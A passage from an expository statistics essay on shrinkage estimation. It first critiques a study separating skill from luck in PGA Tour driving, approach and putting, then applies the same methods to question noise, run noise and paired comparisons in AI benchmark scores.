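θ̂ᵢ = μ + Bᵢ(X̄ᵢ − μ), with Bᵢ = Nᵢ/(Nᵢ + H) and H = σᵢ²/τ².

The reliability B now depends on how many holes a golfer has played. The prior has the same effect as adding H imaginary holes, all played at the group average, to the golfer's real ones. A golfer who has played H real holes has a reliability of one half, and each additional real hole makes the imaginary ones matter less.

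### Estimating the prior and the noise

The formula uses μ, τ² and each σᵢ², which must all be estimated from the data. The noise variance σᵢ² is easy to estimate from the spread of golfer i's results from hole to hole. The skill variance τ² is harder, because golfer i's average has a variance of τ² + vᵢ, where vᵢ = σᵢ²/Nᵢ is the part due to luck.

If all golfers played the same number of holes, we could estimate the variance of skill, τ², by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the averages. Suppose the putting averages over 1,000 holes had a standard deviation of 0.02 strokes, or a variance of 0.00040. If the noise variance were 0.16 per hole, it would be 0.16/1,000 = 0.00016 for each average. That leaves 0.00024 for τ², so the standard deviation of skill would be about 0.015 strokes per hole.

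With unequal numbers of holes, golfers who played less should count for less, since more of their deviation is luck. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, does this with weights wᵢ = 1/(τ² + vᵢ). If we treat the noise variances as known, the estimates satisfy

μ = ΣwᵢX̄ᵢ / Σwᵢ and Σwᵢ²[(X̄ᵢ − μ)² − vᵢ − τ²] = 0.

The second equation sets τ² so that the weighted squared deviations are as large as we would expect from skill and noise together. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so we start with a guess and alternate between them until the values stop changing. If no positive τ² solves the second equation, we set the estimate to zero.

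Brill and Wyner instead use a procedure from their earlier study of baseball pitchers, *Introducing Grid WAR* (2022). It first sets σᵢ² to the variance of each player's own results, and τ² to the variance of all the results pooled together minus the average σᵢ². It then updates μ, τ² and the noise variances in turn until they stop changing, which took four rounds for the pitchers.

The printed equations wrongly treat every hole as an independent draw with variance τ² + σᵢ². Two holes by the same golfer share that golfer's skill, so their results have a covariance of τ². Without that covariance, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two variances, so moving some variance from noise to skill leaves the fit unchanged. The equation for τ² is the sum of the players' equations for σᵢ², so it adds no information. The starting values therefore determine how the variance is divided, and the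 later steps don't correct a bad division. If the golf analysis follows the printed procedure, its estimates of τ² could be well off, and the published results suggest that they are too high.

### The estimated skills

Brill and Wyner report that the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of estimated skill is 0.115 strokes per hole for driving, 0.081 for approach play and 0.043 for putting. Over a 72-hole tournament, these gaps come to 8.3, 5.9 and 3.1 strokes.

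Brill and Wyner add the three gaps to get an edge of more than 17 strokes, but that would require one golfer near the top in all three skills and another near the bottom in all three. If the skills were unrelated, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of overall skill would be √(8.3² + 5.9² + 3.1²), or about 10.6 strokes. The three gaps also describe estimated skills, and properly shrunken estimates are less spread out than true skills, with a standard deviation √B times as large. For putting, the gap in true skill is probably closer to 0.05.

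Some of the highest putting estimates show what happens when golfers have played different amounts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Golfer and season | Holes | Raw average | Shrunken estimate | Implied H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickie Fowler, 2017 | 1,136 | 0.045 | 0.031 | 513 |
| Cameron Smith, 2015 | 470 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 470 |
| Brian Harman, 2017 | 1,575 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 424 |
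| Jordan Spieth, 2015 | 1,148 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 505 |

Shrinkage can rank a player with a good average over many holes above one with a better average over fewer holes. Smith's raw average is well above Fowler's, but Fowler has the higher estimate. Smith played fewer than half as many holes as Fowler, so his average keeps only 50% of its distance from the group mean, compared with 69% for Fowler. Harman overtakes Spieth for the same reason.

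Fowler's lead over Smith is 0.002 strokes per hole, though, and each estimate is uncertain by about 0.01. Under the model, there is only about a 55% chance that Fowler's putting skill in 2017 was higher than Smith's in 2015.

The same rows show how many holes it takes to reach a reliability of one half. Brill and Wyner report that the group mean is close to zero, so the shrunken estimate is about B times the raw average. Solving B = N/(N + H) for H gives

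H = N × (raw average − estimate) / estimate.

For Smith this is 470 × 0.029/0.029 = 470 holes. The seven golfers in the putting table have values from 424 to 513, and a single value of about 480 fits all of them within rounding. The values in the approach table range from 90 to 130 holes. For driving they range from about 4 to 49, with an average near 20. All of these values are calculated from figures rounded to three decimals and assume a prior mean of zero. By these estimates, a golfer needs roughly 500 holes, or 28 rounds, before skill accounts for half the variance in putting averages, but only about 100 holes for approach play and far fewer for driving.

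The range for driving is wide because Brill and Wyner estimate each golfer's noise separately. Shrinkage lowered Brandon Stone's average over 216 holes from 0.168 to 0.137, but it lowered Byeong Hun An's average over 180 holes only from 0.105 to 0.103. This implies that Stone's estimated noise variance is at least about nine times An's. A few very bad drives could produce such a difference over so few holes, so the noise estimates probably need shrinking too.

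### Is putting "nearly indistinguishable from noise"?

Brill and Wyner support their paper's title mainly by counting the golfers whose skill differs significantly from zero. They divide each shrunken estimate by its posterior standard deviation and convert the ratio into a p-value, which is meant to be the probability of a result at least that extreme if the golfer's skill were exactly zero.

Testing 553 golfers at the 5% level should produce about 553 × 0.05 ≈ 28 false positives by luck if no golfer's skill differs from zero. (The paper gives 15.5, an arithmetic slip.) To limit the expected share of false positives among the golfers they pick out, Brill and Wyner use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α/553, where α is the share allowed. The golfers with the k smallest p-values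 are the discoveries. With α set to 10%, there were 259 discoveries in driving, 72 in approach play and 3 in putting.

These counts understate the evidence for putting skill because the test uses shrunken estimates. With a prior mean of zero, the estimate is BX̄ and its posterior variance is Bσ²/N, so the test statistic is

BX̄ / √(Bσ²/N) = √B × X̄/(σ/√N).

The last fraction is the ordinary z-score, the raw average divided by its standard error. The statistic is therefore √B times the ordinary z-score, and the test is strictest where shrinkage is strongest. A z-score of 1.96 is normally enough for significance at the 5% level, but Smith, with a reliability of one half, would need 2.77. For a typical putting season of about 890 holes, the published estimates imply a reliability of 0.65 and a required z-score of 2.43, so a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Brill and Wyner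 mention that their p-values depart slightly from the usual assumptions and expect the effect to be small, but it is not small for putting.

Failing to identify good putters one by one is not evidence that everyone putts equally well. To be one of only three discoveries at α = 10%, a golfer needs a p-value below about 0.0005. Few would reach that threshold even if all 553 differed in skill. If skills followed a bell curve with the variance Brill and Wyner estimated, the same procedure would identify only about 10 to 20 putters. Almost all the others would also differ in skill, but by too little to confirm in one season.

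The actual count of 3 is still below 10 to 20, and the counts in the other two categories also fall short. This is the main reason to think the estimates of τ² are too high. The table compares the published counts with the fitted model's predictions, assuming bell curves and seasons of typical length. The last row shows the value of H that would explain the published counts.

| | Driving | Approach | Putting |
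|---|---|---|---|
| Holes for half reliability, from the published estimates | about 20 | about 110 | about 480 |
| Discoveries the fitted model predicts | about 400 | over 200 | 10 to 20 |
| Discoveries reported | 259 | 72 | 3 |
| Holes for half reliability, from the reported discoveries | about 140 | about 380 | about 600 |

The estimates in the last row are rough, but the counts at the paper's other significance levels give similar values. The three skills stay in the same order, with smaller differences between them. A typical season would have a reliability of about 0.87 for driving, 0.67 for approach play and 0.60 for putting. Stronger shrinkage would also widen Fowler's lead over Smith slightly, to about 0.004 strokes per hole.

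The list of top drivers also suggests that the estimates may not be shrunk enough. Five of the seven played fewer than 500 holes. With enough shrinkage, golfers with short seasons should rarely have extreme estimates unless they really are unusual drivers.

So putting is the hardest of the three skills to measure, and differences in it matter least over a tournament. But by either set of figures, more than half of the variation in putting averages over a typical season comes from skill, so "nearly indistinguishable from noise" is too strong for the group. The phrase fits individual golfers better, since one season is seldom enough to show that a particular player putts better than average.

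Evidence from later rounds also shows that putting skill persists. Data Golf (2018), a golf statistics company, used golfers' past strokes gained in each category to predict their total strokes gained in the next round. A past advantage of one stroke in putting predicted a future advantage of about 0.6 strokes, compared with 1.2 for shots off the tee, 1.0 for approach shots and 0.9 for shots around the green. If past putting were all luck, its coefficient would be close to zero. (The coefficient for tee shots exceeds 1 because good drivers also tend to improve on their past approach play.)

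Smith's later career is a small test of shrinkage. His raw average in 2015 was worth about 1.04 strokes per round, and the shrunken estimate about 0.52. In notes on its 2024 model, Data Golf describes Smith as one of the best putters in the world by mid-2022. Based on his detailed putting data alone, the model would have projected a gain of 0.75 strokes in his next round, but it lowered this to 0.59 because he had few recent rounds with such data. Both figures are closer to the shrunken estimate than to the raw average. This is weak evidence, because Smith is only one well-known golfer and his skill may have changed after 2015.

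### Other ways to model golf skill

Studies of whole rounds provide a check on these figures. For 108 major tournaments, Stigler and Stigler estimated a median skill variance of 2.50 and a median luck variance of 8.13, in squared strokes per round. Dividing the luck variance by the skill variance gives the number of rounds at which reliability reaches 0.5, which is 3.3 rounds, or about 59 holes. After four rounds reliability is 0.55, so luck still accounts for nearly half of the variance in total scores among golfers who play all four.

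Regulars on the PGA Tour are closer in skill than the entrants to a major. Among the 299 golfers in Broadie's rankings, all with at least 120 rounds, the top ten gained an average of 1.84 strokes per round and the bottom ten lost 1.36. If skill follows a bell curve, those averages imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 strokes. With the same luck variance, reaching a reliability of one half would take around 16 rounds, or 280 holes.

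The value of H for total scores, 280 holes, should be consistent with the values for the separate skills. If driving, approach play and putting were unrelated and contributed equal noise, H for the total would be the harmonic mean of the three separate values. That mean is about 50 holes using the published estimates and about 260 using the values worked out from the discoveries. The second is much closer to 280, another sign that Brill and Wyner's model shrinks too little, especially for driving and approach play.

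Rendleman (2025), in *Shotmaking on the PGA TOUR*, split each round from 2003 to 2020 into separate imaginary contests for drives, approach shots, short shots and putts. Winning any of them took a lot of luck, but driving took much less than the other three. This supports grouping approach play with putting rather than treating putting as a special case, though the two differ more in Data Golf's coefficients. In the earlier study of 11 groups of golfers, Rendleman estimated the balance of skill and luck from how far scores regressed toward the mean between the first and second rounds. Models that gave each player a fixed skill produced nearly identical estimates, so the estimated balance doesn't seem to depend much on the method.

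All of these models treat skill as constant over some period. In *What it Takes to Win on the PGA TOUR*, Connolly and Rendleman (2010) let it change. They fitted a smooth curve over time to the scores of each golfer with at least 91 rounds and a straight line for those with 10 to 90. They did not shrink the golfers' skills toward a common mean, so their approach suits players with long records. They report that winning a typical four-round tournament takes about 10 strokes of good luck, which is about the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of skill calculated above.

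Their model also allows for streaks, which matter because σ²/N is accurate only if luck on one hole is unrelated to luck on the next. If luck persisted, averages would be noisier than the formula implies. In earlier work on 253 golfers, Connolly and Rendleman found convincing evidence of streaky play for only about 14, so the formula is reasonable for most.

If skill changes over time, old rounds are less informative than recent ones. Data Golf's 2024 model gives 48% of the weight in one of its two averages to a golfer's latest 20 rounds, while keeping some weight on rounds more than 150 back. Giving recent rounds more weight makes the average noisier. In an earlier version, each round got a constant percentage less weight than the round after it, and the latest 50 rounds got about 70% of the weight. An average with those weights is as noisy as a plain average of about 83 rounds, however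 long the golfer's career. Data Golf accordingly finds that averages weighted toward recent rounds need more shrinkage, even though they can predict better.

Data Golf chooses the amount of shrinkage by checking which version best predicts rounds held back from the fitting. Even for golfers with 150 rounds or more, a weighted average of +2 strokes might lead to a prediction of only +1.8. Playing a stroke per round better than expected during a tournament raises a veteran's estimate by 0.02 to 0.03 strokes, but can raise a newcomer's by 0.2 to 0.3.

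Data Golf also shrinks its estimates of how erratic each golfer is, because a golfer's past variability is a poor predictor of the next year's. A golfer whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 strokes might get an estimate of 2.88 for the following season. Stigler and Stigler found no clear difference in how much luck affected the best and worst finishers at two majors in 2005. Both results favor pulling the noise variances toward a common value over estimating each one separately, which led to such different treatment of Stone and An.

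### Where golfers are not exchangeable

Brill and Wyner shrink every golfer toward the same mean. That is appropriate if the golfers are exchangeable, but the number of holes a golfer plays is evidence of skill, because better players qualify for more tournaments and stay on the tour longer.

Newcomers to the PGA Tour play much worse than average. In *Probabilistic Forecasting of PGA Tour Events*, Linnankoski (2026) fitted a curve to average performance by the number of rounds golfers had previously played on the tour. Golfers making their debut scored about 2.1 strokes per round worse than an average field, while those who had played 20 rounds scored only 0.4 worse. For golfers with close to zero past rounds, Data Golf also predicts performance about 2 strokes worse than the tour average.

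Linnankoski still uses the weight N/(N + σ²/τ²), with N counted in rounds, but shrinks each newcomer toward the curve instead of a single mean. After four rounds, the curve is about 1.2 strokes worse than the field. Suppose a golfer has matched the field over those four rounds and the weight is one half. Shrinking toward the field average would keep the estimate level with the field, while shrinking toward the curve would put it 0.6 strokes worse than the field. For players with few rounds, Linnankoski found that this method had smaller errors than either the golfer's own average or the curve alone.

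The prior mean gets a weight of 1 − B, which is largest for golfers with the fewest holes, so the choice of prior mean affects their estimates most. Brill and Wyner's minimum of 150 holes removes the most extreme cases. The problem was worse for Connolly and Rendleman, because 643 of the 1,731 players in their data had only two scores. Most of these players were occasional qualifiers for a major, so Connolly and Rendleman dropped everyone with fewer than 10 scores. Rendleman (2025) kept such players but treated everyone with fewer than 10 rounds in a year as a single golfer.

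Golfers also play fewer holes when they play badly, because most tournaments cut about half the field after two rounds. Stigler and Stigler point out that the cut depends only on scores already in the data, so a likelihood that uses all of those scores needs no correction for it. The correction for newcomers is still necessary, because past success affects who gets to enter tournaments.

The cut also makes the competition stronger. Linnankoski found that scores in the last two rounds were 0.47 strokes lower on average because the weaker half of the field had been eliminated. Beating the remaining players by a stroke takes more skill than beating the full field by a stroke, so Linnankoski adds the estimated average skill of the players in each round to every result in that round. Brill and Wyner's model has no term for the field or the course, so a golfer who mostly plays easy courses could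 look more skilled than one who mostly plays hard ones.

Finally, some of the 553 cases are different seasons by the same golfer. Jordan Spieth's 2015 and 2017 seasons are both among the top seven for approach play, with raw averages of 0.065 and 0.087 strokes per hole. The model treats them as two unrelated draws from the population and shrinks both toward the group mean. Someone who knew both were Spieth's would expect them to be similar and use each to improve the estimate for the other.

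## How much of an AI benchmark score is noise

Unlike a golfer, a language model can repeat a task many times under identical conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this lets evaluators measure two kinds of noise separately. Question noise comes from which questions ended up in the benchmark. Run noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, which means the model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

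### Question noise and run noise

Suppose a benchmark has n questions and a model answers each one m times. The model gets question i right on a single attempt with probability pᵢ. The model's latent skill θ is the average of p over the population of similar questions. The question variance Q is the variance of p across questions. The run variance R is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a given question.

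The average of m runs on question i varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m, and pᵢ itself varies around θ with variance Q. These two variances add up, and averaging over n independently drawn questions divides the total by n:

Var(score) = (Q + R/m) / n.

More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) illustrates this with a benchmark on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Q is 1/12 and R is 1/6. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points after one run and 3.5 after four, and no number of runs brings it below 2.9. One run on 300 questions also gives a standard error of 2.9.

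For right-or-wrong questions, Q is the average of p² minus θ², and R is θ minus the average of p², so they always add up to θ(1 − θ), the σ² of a single trial. Two tests with the same average score therefore have the same total noise but can split it differently between Q and R. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's work on statistical models, gives an example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, they answered each table problem more consistently from run to run, but their success rates varied more from problem to problem.

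Estimating Q and R takes at least two runs per question. If each question is run m times and p̂ is the share of runs that got it right, the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × m/(m − 1) across questions is an unbiased estimate of R. The variance of p̂ across questions estimates Q + R/m, so subtracting the estimated R/m gives an estimate of Q, just as a subtraction separated skill from luck in golf.

### How large each part is

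Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the noise for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and the site's automatic judge graded the programs. Question noise was much larger. For the median model, unlimited runs would reduce the variance of the score by a factor of only 1.34, which narrows a confidence interval by 14%. Adding about 34 problems and running each problem once would do as much. Repetition helps so little here because, on average, models got the same result on all five attempts at a problem about 80% of the time.

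The factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, and it depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 where they could, and they expect more run noise at the higher temperatures that many evaluations use.

Run noise can be larger for agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures with each model, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. For each combination, the standard deviation of the score across the ten runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

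The variance between runs on the same 500 tasks is R/500, so we can use these figures to estimate run noise as a share of the total, θ(1 − θ). DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so R is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, or about half of the total of 0.23. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on the other scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so its share is about a quarter, close to the median for the LeetCode problems. These shares are rough, since a standard deviation from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. Wang shows that R can be estimated much more precisely from the question-by-question results than from the ten overall scores.

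Agents are sensitive to chance because an early difference can affect every later step. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical text for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then diverged slightly. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Both of those runs were at temperature zero, where output can still vary because of things like rounding and how the server groups requests. Lowering the temperature can also change the skill being measured. With one scaffold, it cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn run noise into question noise. If the model in Miller's example always gave its more likely answer, it would be always right or always wrong on each question. R would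 fall from 1/6 to zero, but Q would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs would no longer reduce the noise.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the wording of the prompt as a third source of noise, which evaluators can reduce by averaging scores over several wordings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a language model grades the answers, adding more questions doesn't remove all of the error. For example, the grader may give one model higher scores on every question because of its style.

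If the total number of attempts is fixed and new questions cost nothing, the best plan is to ask each question once. But good questions are often expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that if a new question costs c times as much as an attempt, the best number of attempts per question is √(cR/Q). By their figures, that number is five when a new question costs about as much as 88 attempts. They conclude that the main reason to run their benchmark two or three times is to estimate Q and R.

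### Skill on these questions, or on questions like them

The right error bar depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on exactly these n questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the population of similar questions. The variance is R/(nm) for benchmark accuracy, because question noise doesn't affect it, and the full formula applies for generalized accuracy.

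GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, passed 59.6% of its 495 attempts at 99 LeetCode problems with the more detailed prompt. Its estimated Q of 0.188 and R of 0.055 give a standard error of about 1.0 point for its score on those 99 problems and 4.5 points for its score on problems like them. Treating all 495 attempts as independent gives 2.2 points, which is too large for the first and too small for the second. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 95% intervals computed that way contained the population value only 60 to 72% of the time.

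Wang argues that the fixed questions are the right target only when they matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. Otherwise, question noise has to be included. The spread of a model's scores over many runs of one benchmark doesn't include it. Bjarnason and colleagues also leave it out when they estimate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but leave some doubt about which is better on other tasks.

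Run-to-run noise alone can change the order of models on a short test. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of four sets of 30 competition math problems. On the hardest set, single-run rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 with the ranking from all 80 runs, so about one pair of models in ten was ordered differently even though the problems were the same. A different set of 30 problems would cause further changes.

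The population a benchmark is meant to represent can also include new subjects, not just more questions of the same kind. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 57 subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when every answer was treated as a separate unit. When the 57 subjects were instead treated as a sample of possible subjects, the differences in average score stayed the same, but their standard errors grew and the rank intervals of several models overlapped. Variation between subjects mattered more than variation between prompts.

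None of these formulas can correct for a benchmark that doesn't represent the population of interest. The LeetCode problems were the most recent ones available, not a random sample, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that treating them as random is an idealization. The question variance is still useful as a minimum estimate of how much scores would change with a new set of problems.

### What sharing questions does

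In the eight-model example used to introduce James–Stein, each model answered its own set of 100 questions, but in practice models usually answer the same set. If that set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose the errors of any two models have correlation ρ (rho). We can write each model's error as a shared part with variance ρσ²/N plus a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ²/N. The shared part cancels when we subtract one score from another or from the group mean, so the noise variance that affects ranking is (1 − ρ)σ² per question instead of σ².

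With ρ = 0.5, the noise variance of 24.75 in the eight-model example falls to 12.375. The scores and the sum of squared deviations stay the same, so the shrinkage factor becomes

1 − (5 × 12.375)/168 ≈ 0.63,

compared with 0.26 before. (The James–Stein proof still works, because the deviations from the group mean behave like those of independent scores with the smaller variance.)

| | | | | | | | | |
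|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score (%) | 62 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Estimate, separate questions (%) | 56.8 | 56.3 | 55.8 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Estimate, shared questions (%) | 59.4 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 50.6 |

The same scores are now much better evidence that the models differ in skill. Eight equally skilled models would produce scores at least this spread out only about 6% of the time, compared with 45% if each model answered separate questions.

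Giving the models the same questions makes their order more reliable but their overall level less reliable. The standard error of the group mean is 1.8 points with separate questions and 3.7 with shared ones, because the shared luck doesn't average out over the eight models. The estimates in the last row are therefore more useful for comparing the models than for judging how good each one is.

For two models and right-or-wrong questions, there is a simple formula that doesn't require estimating ρ. Let b be the share of questions that only model A gets right, and c the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is b − c, and with one run per question its standard error is

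√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

Suppose the top two models, A and B, answered the same 100 questions. Both were right on 49 and both were wrong on 27. Of the other 24, only A was right on 13 and only B was right on 11. The scores are 62% and 60%, as before. The standard error of the 2-point lead is 4.9 points when the models are compared question by question, and 6.9 when that pairing is ignored. Even with pairing, a 2-point lead would need about 2,300 questions to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

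The correlation in this example is about 0.5, which is typical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. If both scores have the same variance, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, so this rule implies that ρ is about 0.5. There are exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, their errors are closer to independent. (Miller says a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but that is a slip. It reduces it by half.)

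Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the question noise cancels in a comparison, but run noise doesn't because each model's runs vary independently. Wang found that run noise is usually larger than question noise for differences between models. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from runs. By that estimate, unlimited runs would make the total standard error at least 2.2 times smaller.

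This is compatible with the small benefit from repetition that Zhou and colleagues report, since their factor of 1.34 is for one model's score. Suppose two models average 50% on 100 questions, with Q and R both equal to 0.125, and their values of p have a correlation of 0.9. Going from one run to unlimited runs reduces the standard error of each model's score from 5.0 points to 3.5, and that of the difference between their scores from 5.2 points to 1.6.

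Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores that both models answered the same problems. Pairing their results on each problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

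The benefit is greatest for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). An unpaired comparison found no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each version over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The standard error from questions was only about a sixth of that from runs.

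But pairing and repetition don't always establish a clear ranking. Zhou and colleagues paired their models and used five runs of each, but couldn't distinguish the two models at the 95% level in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs on their leaderboard.

### How many questions a reliable test needs

A benchmark needs σ²/τ² independent questions to reach a reliability of one half, the same formula as for holes of golf. At 75% accuracy, σ² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

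| Standard deviation of skill | Questions for reliability 0.5 | Reliability with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 75 | 0.87 |
| 2 points | about 470 | 0.52 |
| 1 point | about 1,900 | 0.21 |

The contrast is similar in golf, where a modest number of holes reveals much of the difference in players' driving skill, but it takes hundreds to do the same for putting.

These figures assume one run per question and separate questions for each model. If the models share questions and ρ is 0.5, half as many questions are enough for ranking. A reliability of 0.9 requires nine times as many questions as a reliability of 0.5. For skills with a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be about 4,200 separate questions or 2,100 shared ones.

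Many benchmarks of difficult skills are much smaller, because good questions are hard to produce. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and the AIME math competition, with 15 problems. It also cites a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost about $2 million to label.

A benchmark can contain less information than its number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so one misread passage may lead to several wrong answers. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. DROP was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The same correction made its standard error 1.9 times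 as large, so it was equivalent to about 700 independent questions.

### Few questions and extreme scores

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes the noise follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few questions or the score is near 0 or 100%. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

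Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also performed poorly on small benchmarks.

Two simple alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval uses the noise variance implied by each possible true accuracy instead of the one implied by the observed score. The other method starts with a prior that treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After y right answers out of n, the posterior is a beta distribution (one of a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1) with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y. The central 95% of this posterior runs from 76% to 99% for 19 right answers out of 20,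 and from 84% to 99.9% for 20 out of 20. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 also starts at 84%.

The beta distribution can also describe the skills of a whole group of models. Suppose those skills follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and each model answers n separate questions. The numbers of right answers then follow what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and the posterior mean for a model with y right answers is

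(α + y) / (α + β + n).

This has the same effect as adding α + β imaginary questions, α of them answered correctly, just as the golf formula added imaginary holes. The reliability is n/(n + α + β). For a group with mean skill μ and skill variance τ², α + β equals μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1. In the example with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, α + β is 95. A model that scored 74% on 100 questions is estimated at 67%, the same as with bell curves.

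The bell-curve formula and the beta-binomial model can disagree near 0% and 100%. Suppose a group has an average skill of 97% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and one model gets 50 out of 50 questions right. If we estimate the noise from that model's own score, we get zero, and the bell-curve formula leaves the estimate at 100%. The beta-binomial model adds about 72 imaginary questions and gives 98.2%. An evaluator can estimate α and β by maximum likelihood from the whole group's scores, which makes this an empirical Bayes method.

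The beta-binomial model can also describe repeated runs, with the beta distribution now giving the spread of p across questions for a single model. The share of run noise, R/(Q + R), is then (α + β)/(α + β + 1). Devstral-2's share of about a quarter gives α + β ≈ 0.35. Such a small value means p is close to 0 or 1 for most tasks.

This model also uses an agent's average score and run-to-run standard deviation to predict the share of tasks it will solve at least once in five tries and the share it will solve every time. For Devstral-2, the predictions were 76% and 51%, and the actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. The predictions for DeepSWE-preview were less accurate, at 59% and 13% compared with actual figures of 52.9% and 15.5%. DeepSWE-preview's run-to-run standard deviation may be an overestimate, or the beta curve may fit its results less well.

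The choice of prior matters a lot when there are few runs. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own prior, in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The method has exact formulas and doesn't need the bell curve. But the prior counts as two imaginary attempts per question, one right and one wrong, so a model that solves every problem on its only run gets a posterior mean of 67%. Real success rates are mostly near 0 or 1, so this pulls the estimate much too far toward 50%. It pulls all the models in the same way, though, so they rank in the same order as with plain averages.

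The simple beta-binomial model treats the AI models' errors as independent, so it shrinks the differences between them too much if they answered the same questions, for the reason shown in the eight-model example. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In NIST's test on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, these mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. However, they depend on more assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine.

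## Tests of shrinkage on AI benchmarks with few questions or runs

Shrinkage requires a group of related scores, and tests on AI benchmarks have used several kinds of group. Some studies pool one model's scores across topics, so that its results in physics and chemistry help estimate its accuracy in astronomy. Others pool one model's success rates across tasks. Shrinking the scores on a leaderboard would mean pooling the scores of many models, as in the eight-model example.

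The choice of group matters because reliability depends on how much the members really differ. Suppose each score comes from 100 questions, with accuracy around 75%. If the group is one model's topics, and its true accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 0.92 and shrinkage hardly changes the score. The reliability is only 0.18 if the group is a set of rival models whose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points. A large gain from shrinkage in one kind of group is therefore a poor guide to the gain in another.

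### Pooling across topics

Many benchmarks cover dozens of topics with only a few questions on each. In an early test of shrinkage for this problem, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combined a model's raw score on a topic with a prediction. The prediction comes from a regression that uses the text of the questions, the model's average confidence in its answers, and separate constants for each model and task. If the raw score is Z and the prediction is f, the estimate is

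f + A/(A + v) × (Z − f).

Here v is the noise variance of the raw score, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. This is the formula used for golfers, except that each topic has its own target. To estimate A, Fogliato and colleagues average (Z − f)² − v over all topics and replace a negative result with zero.

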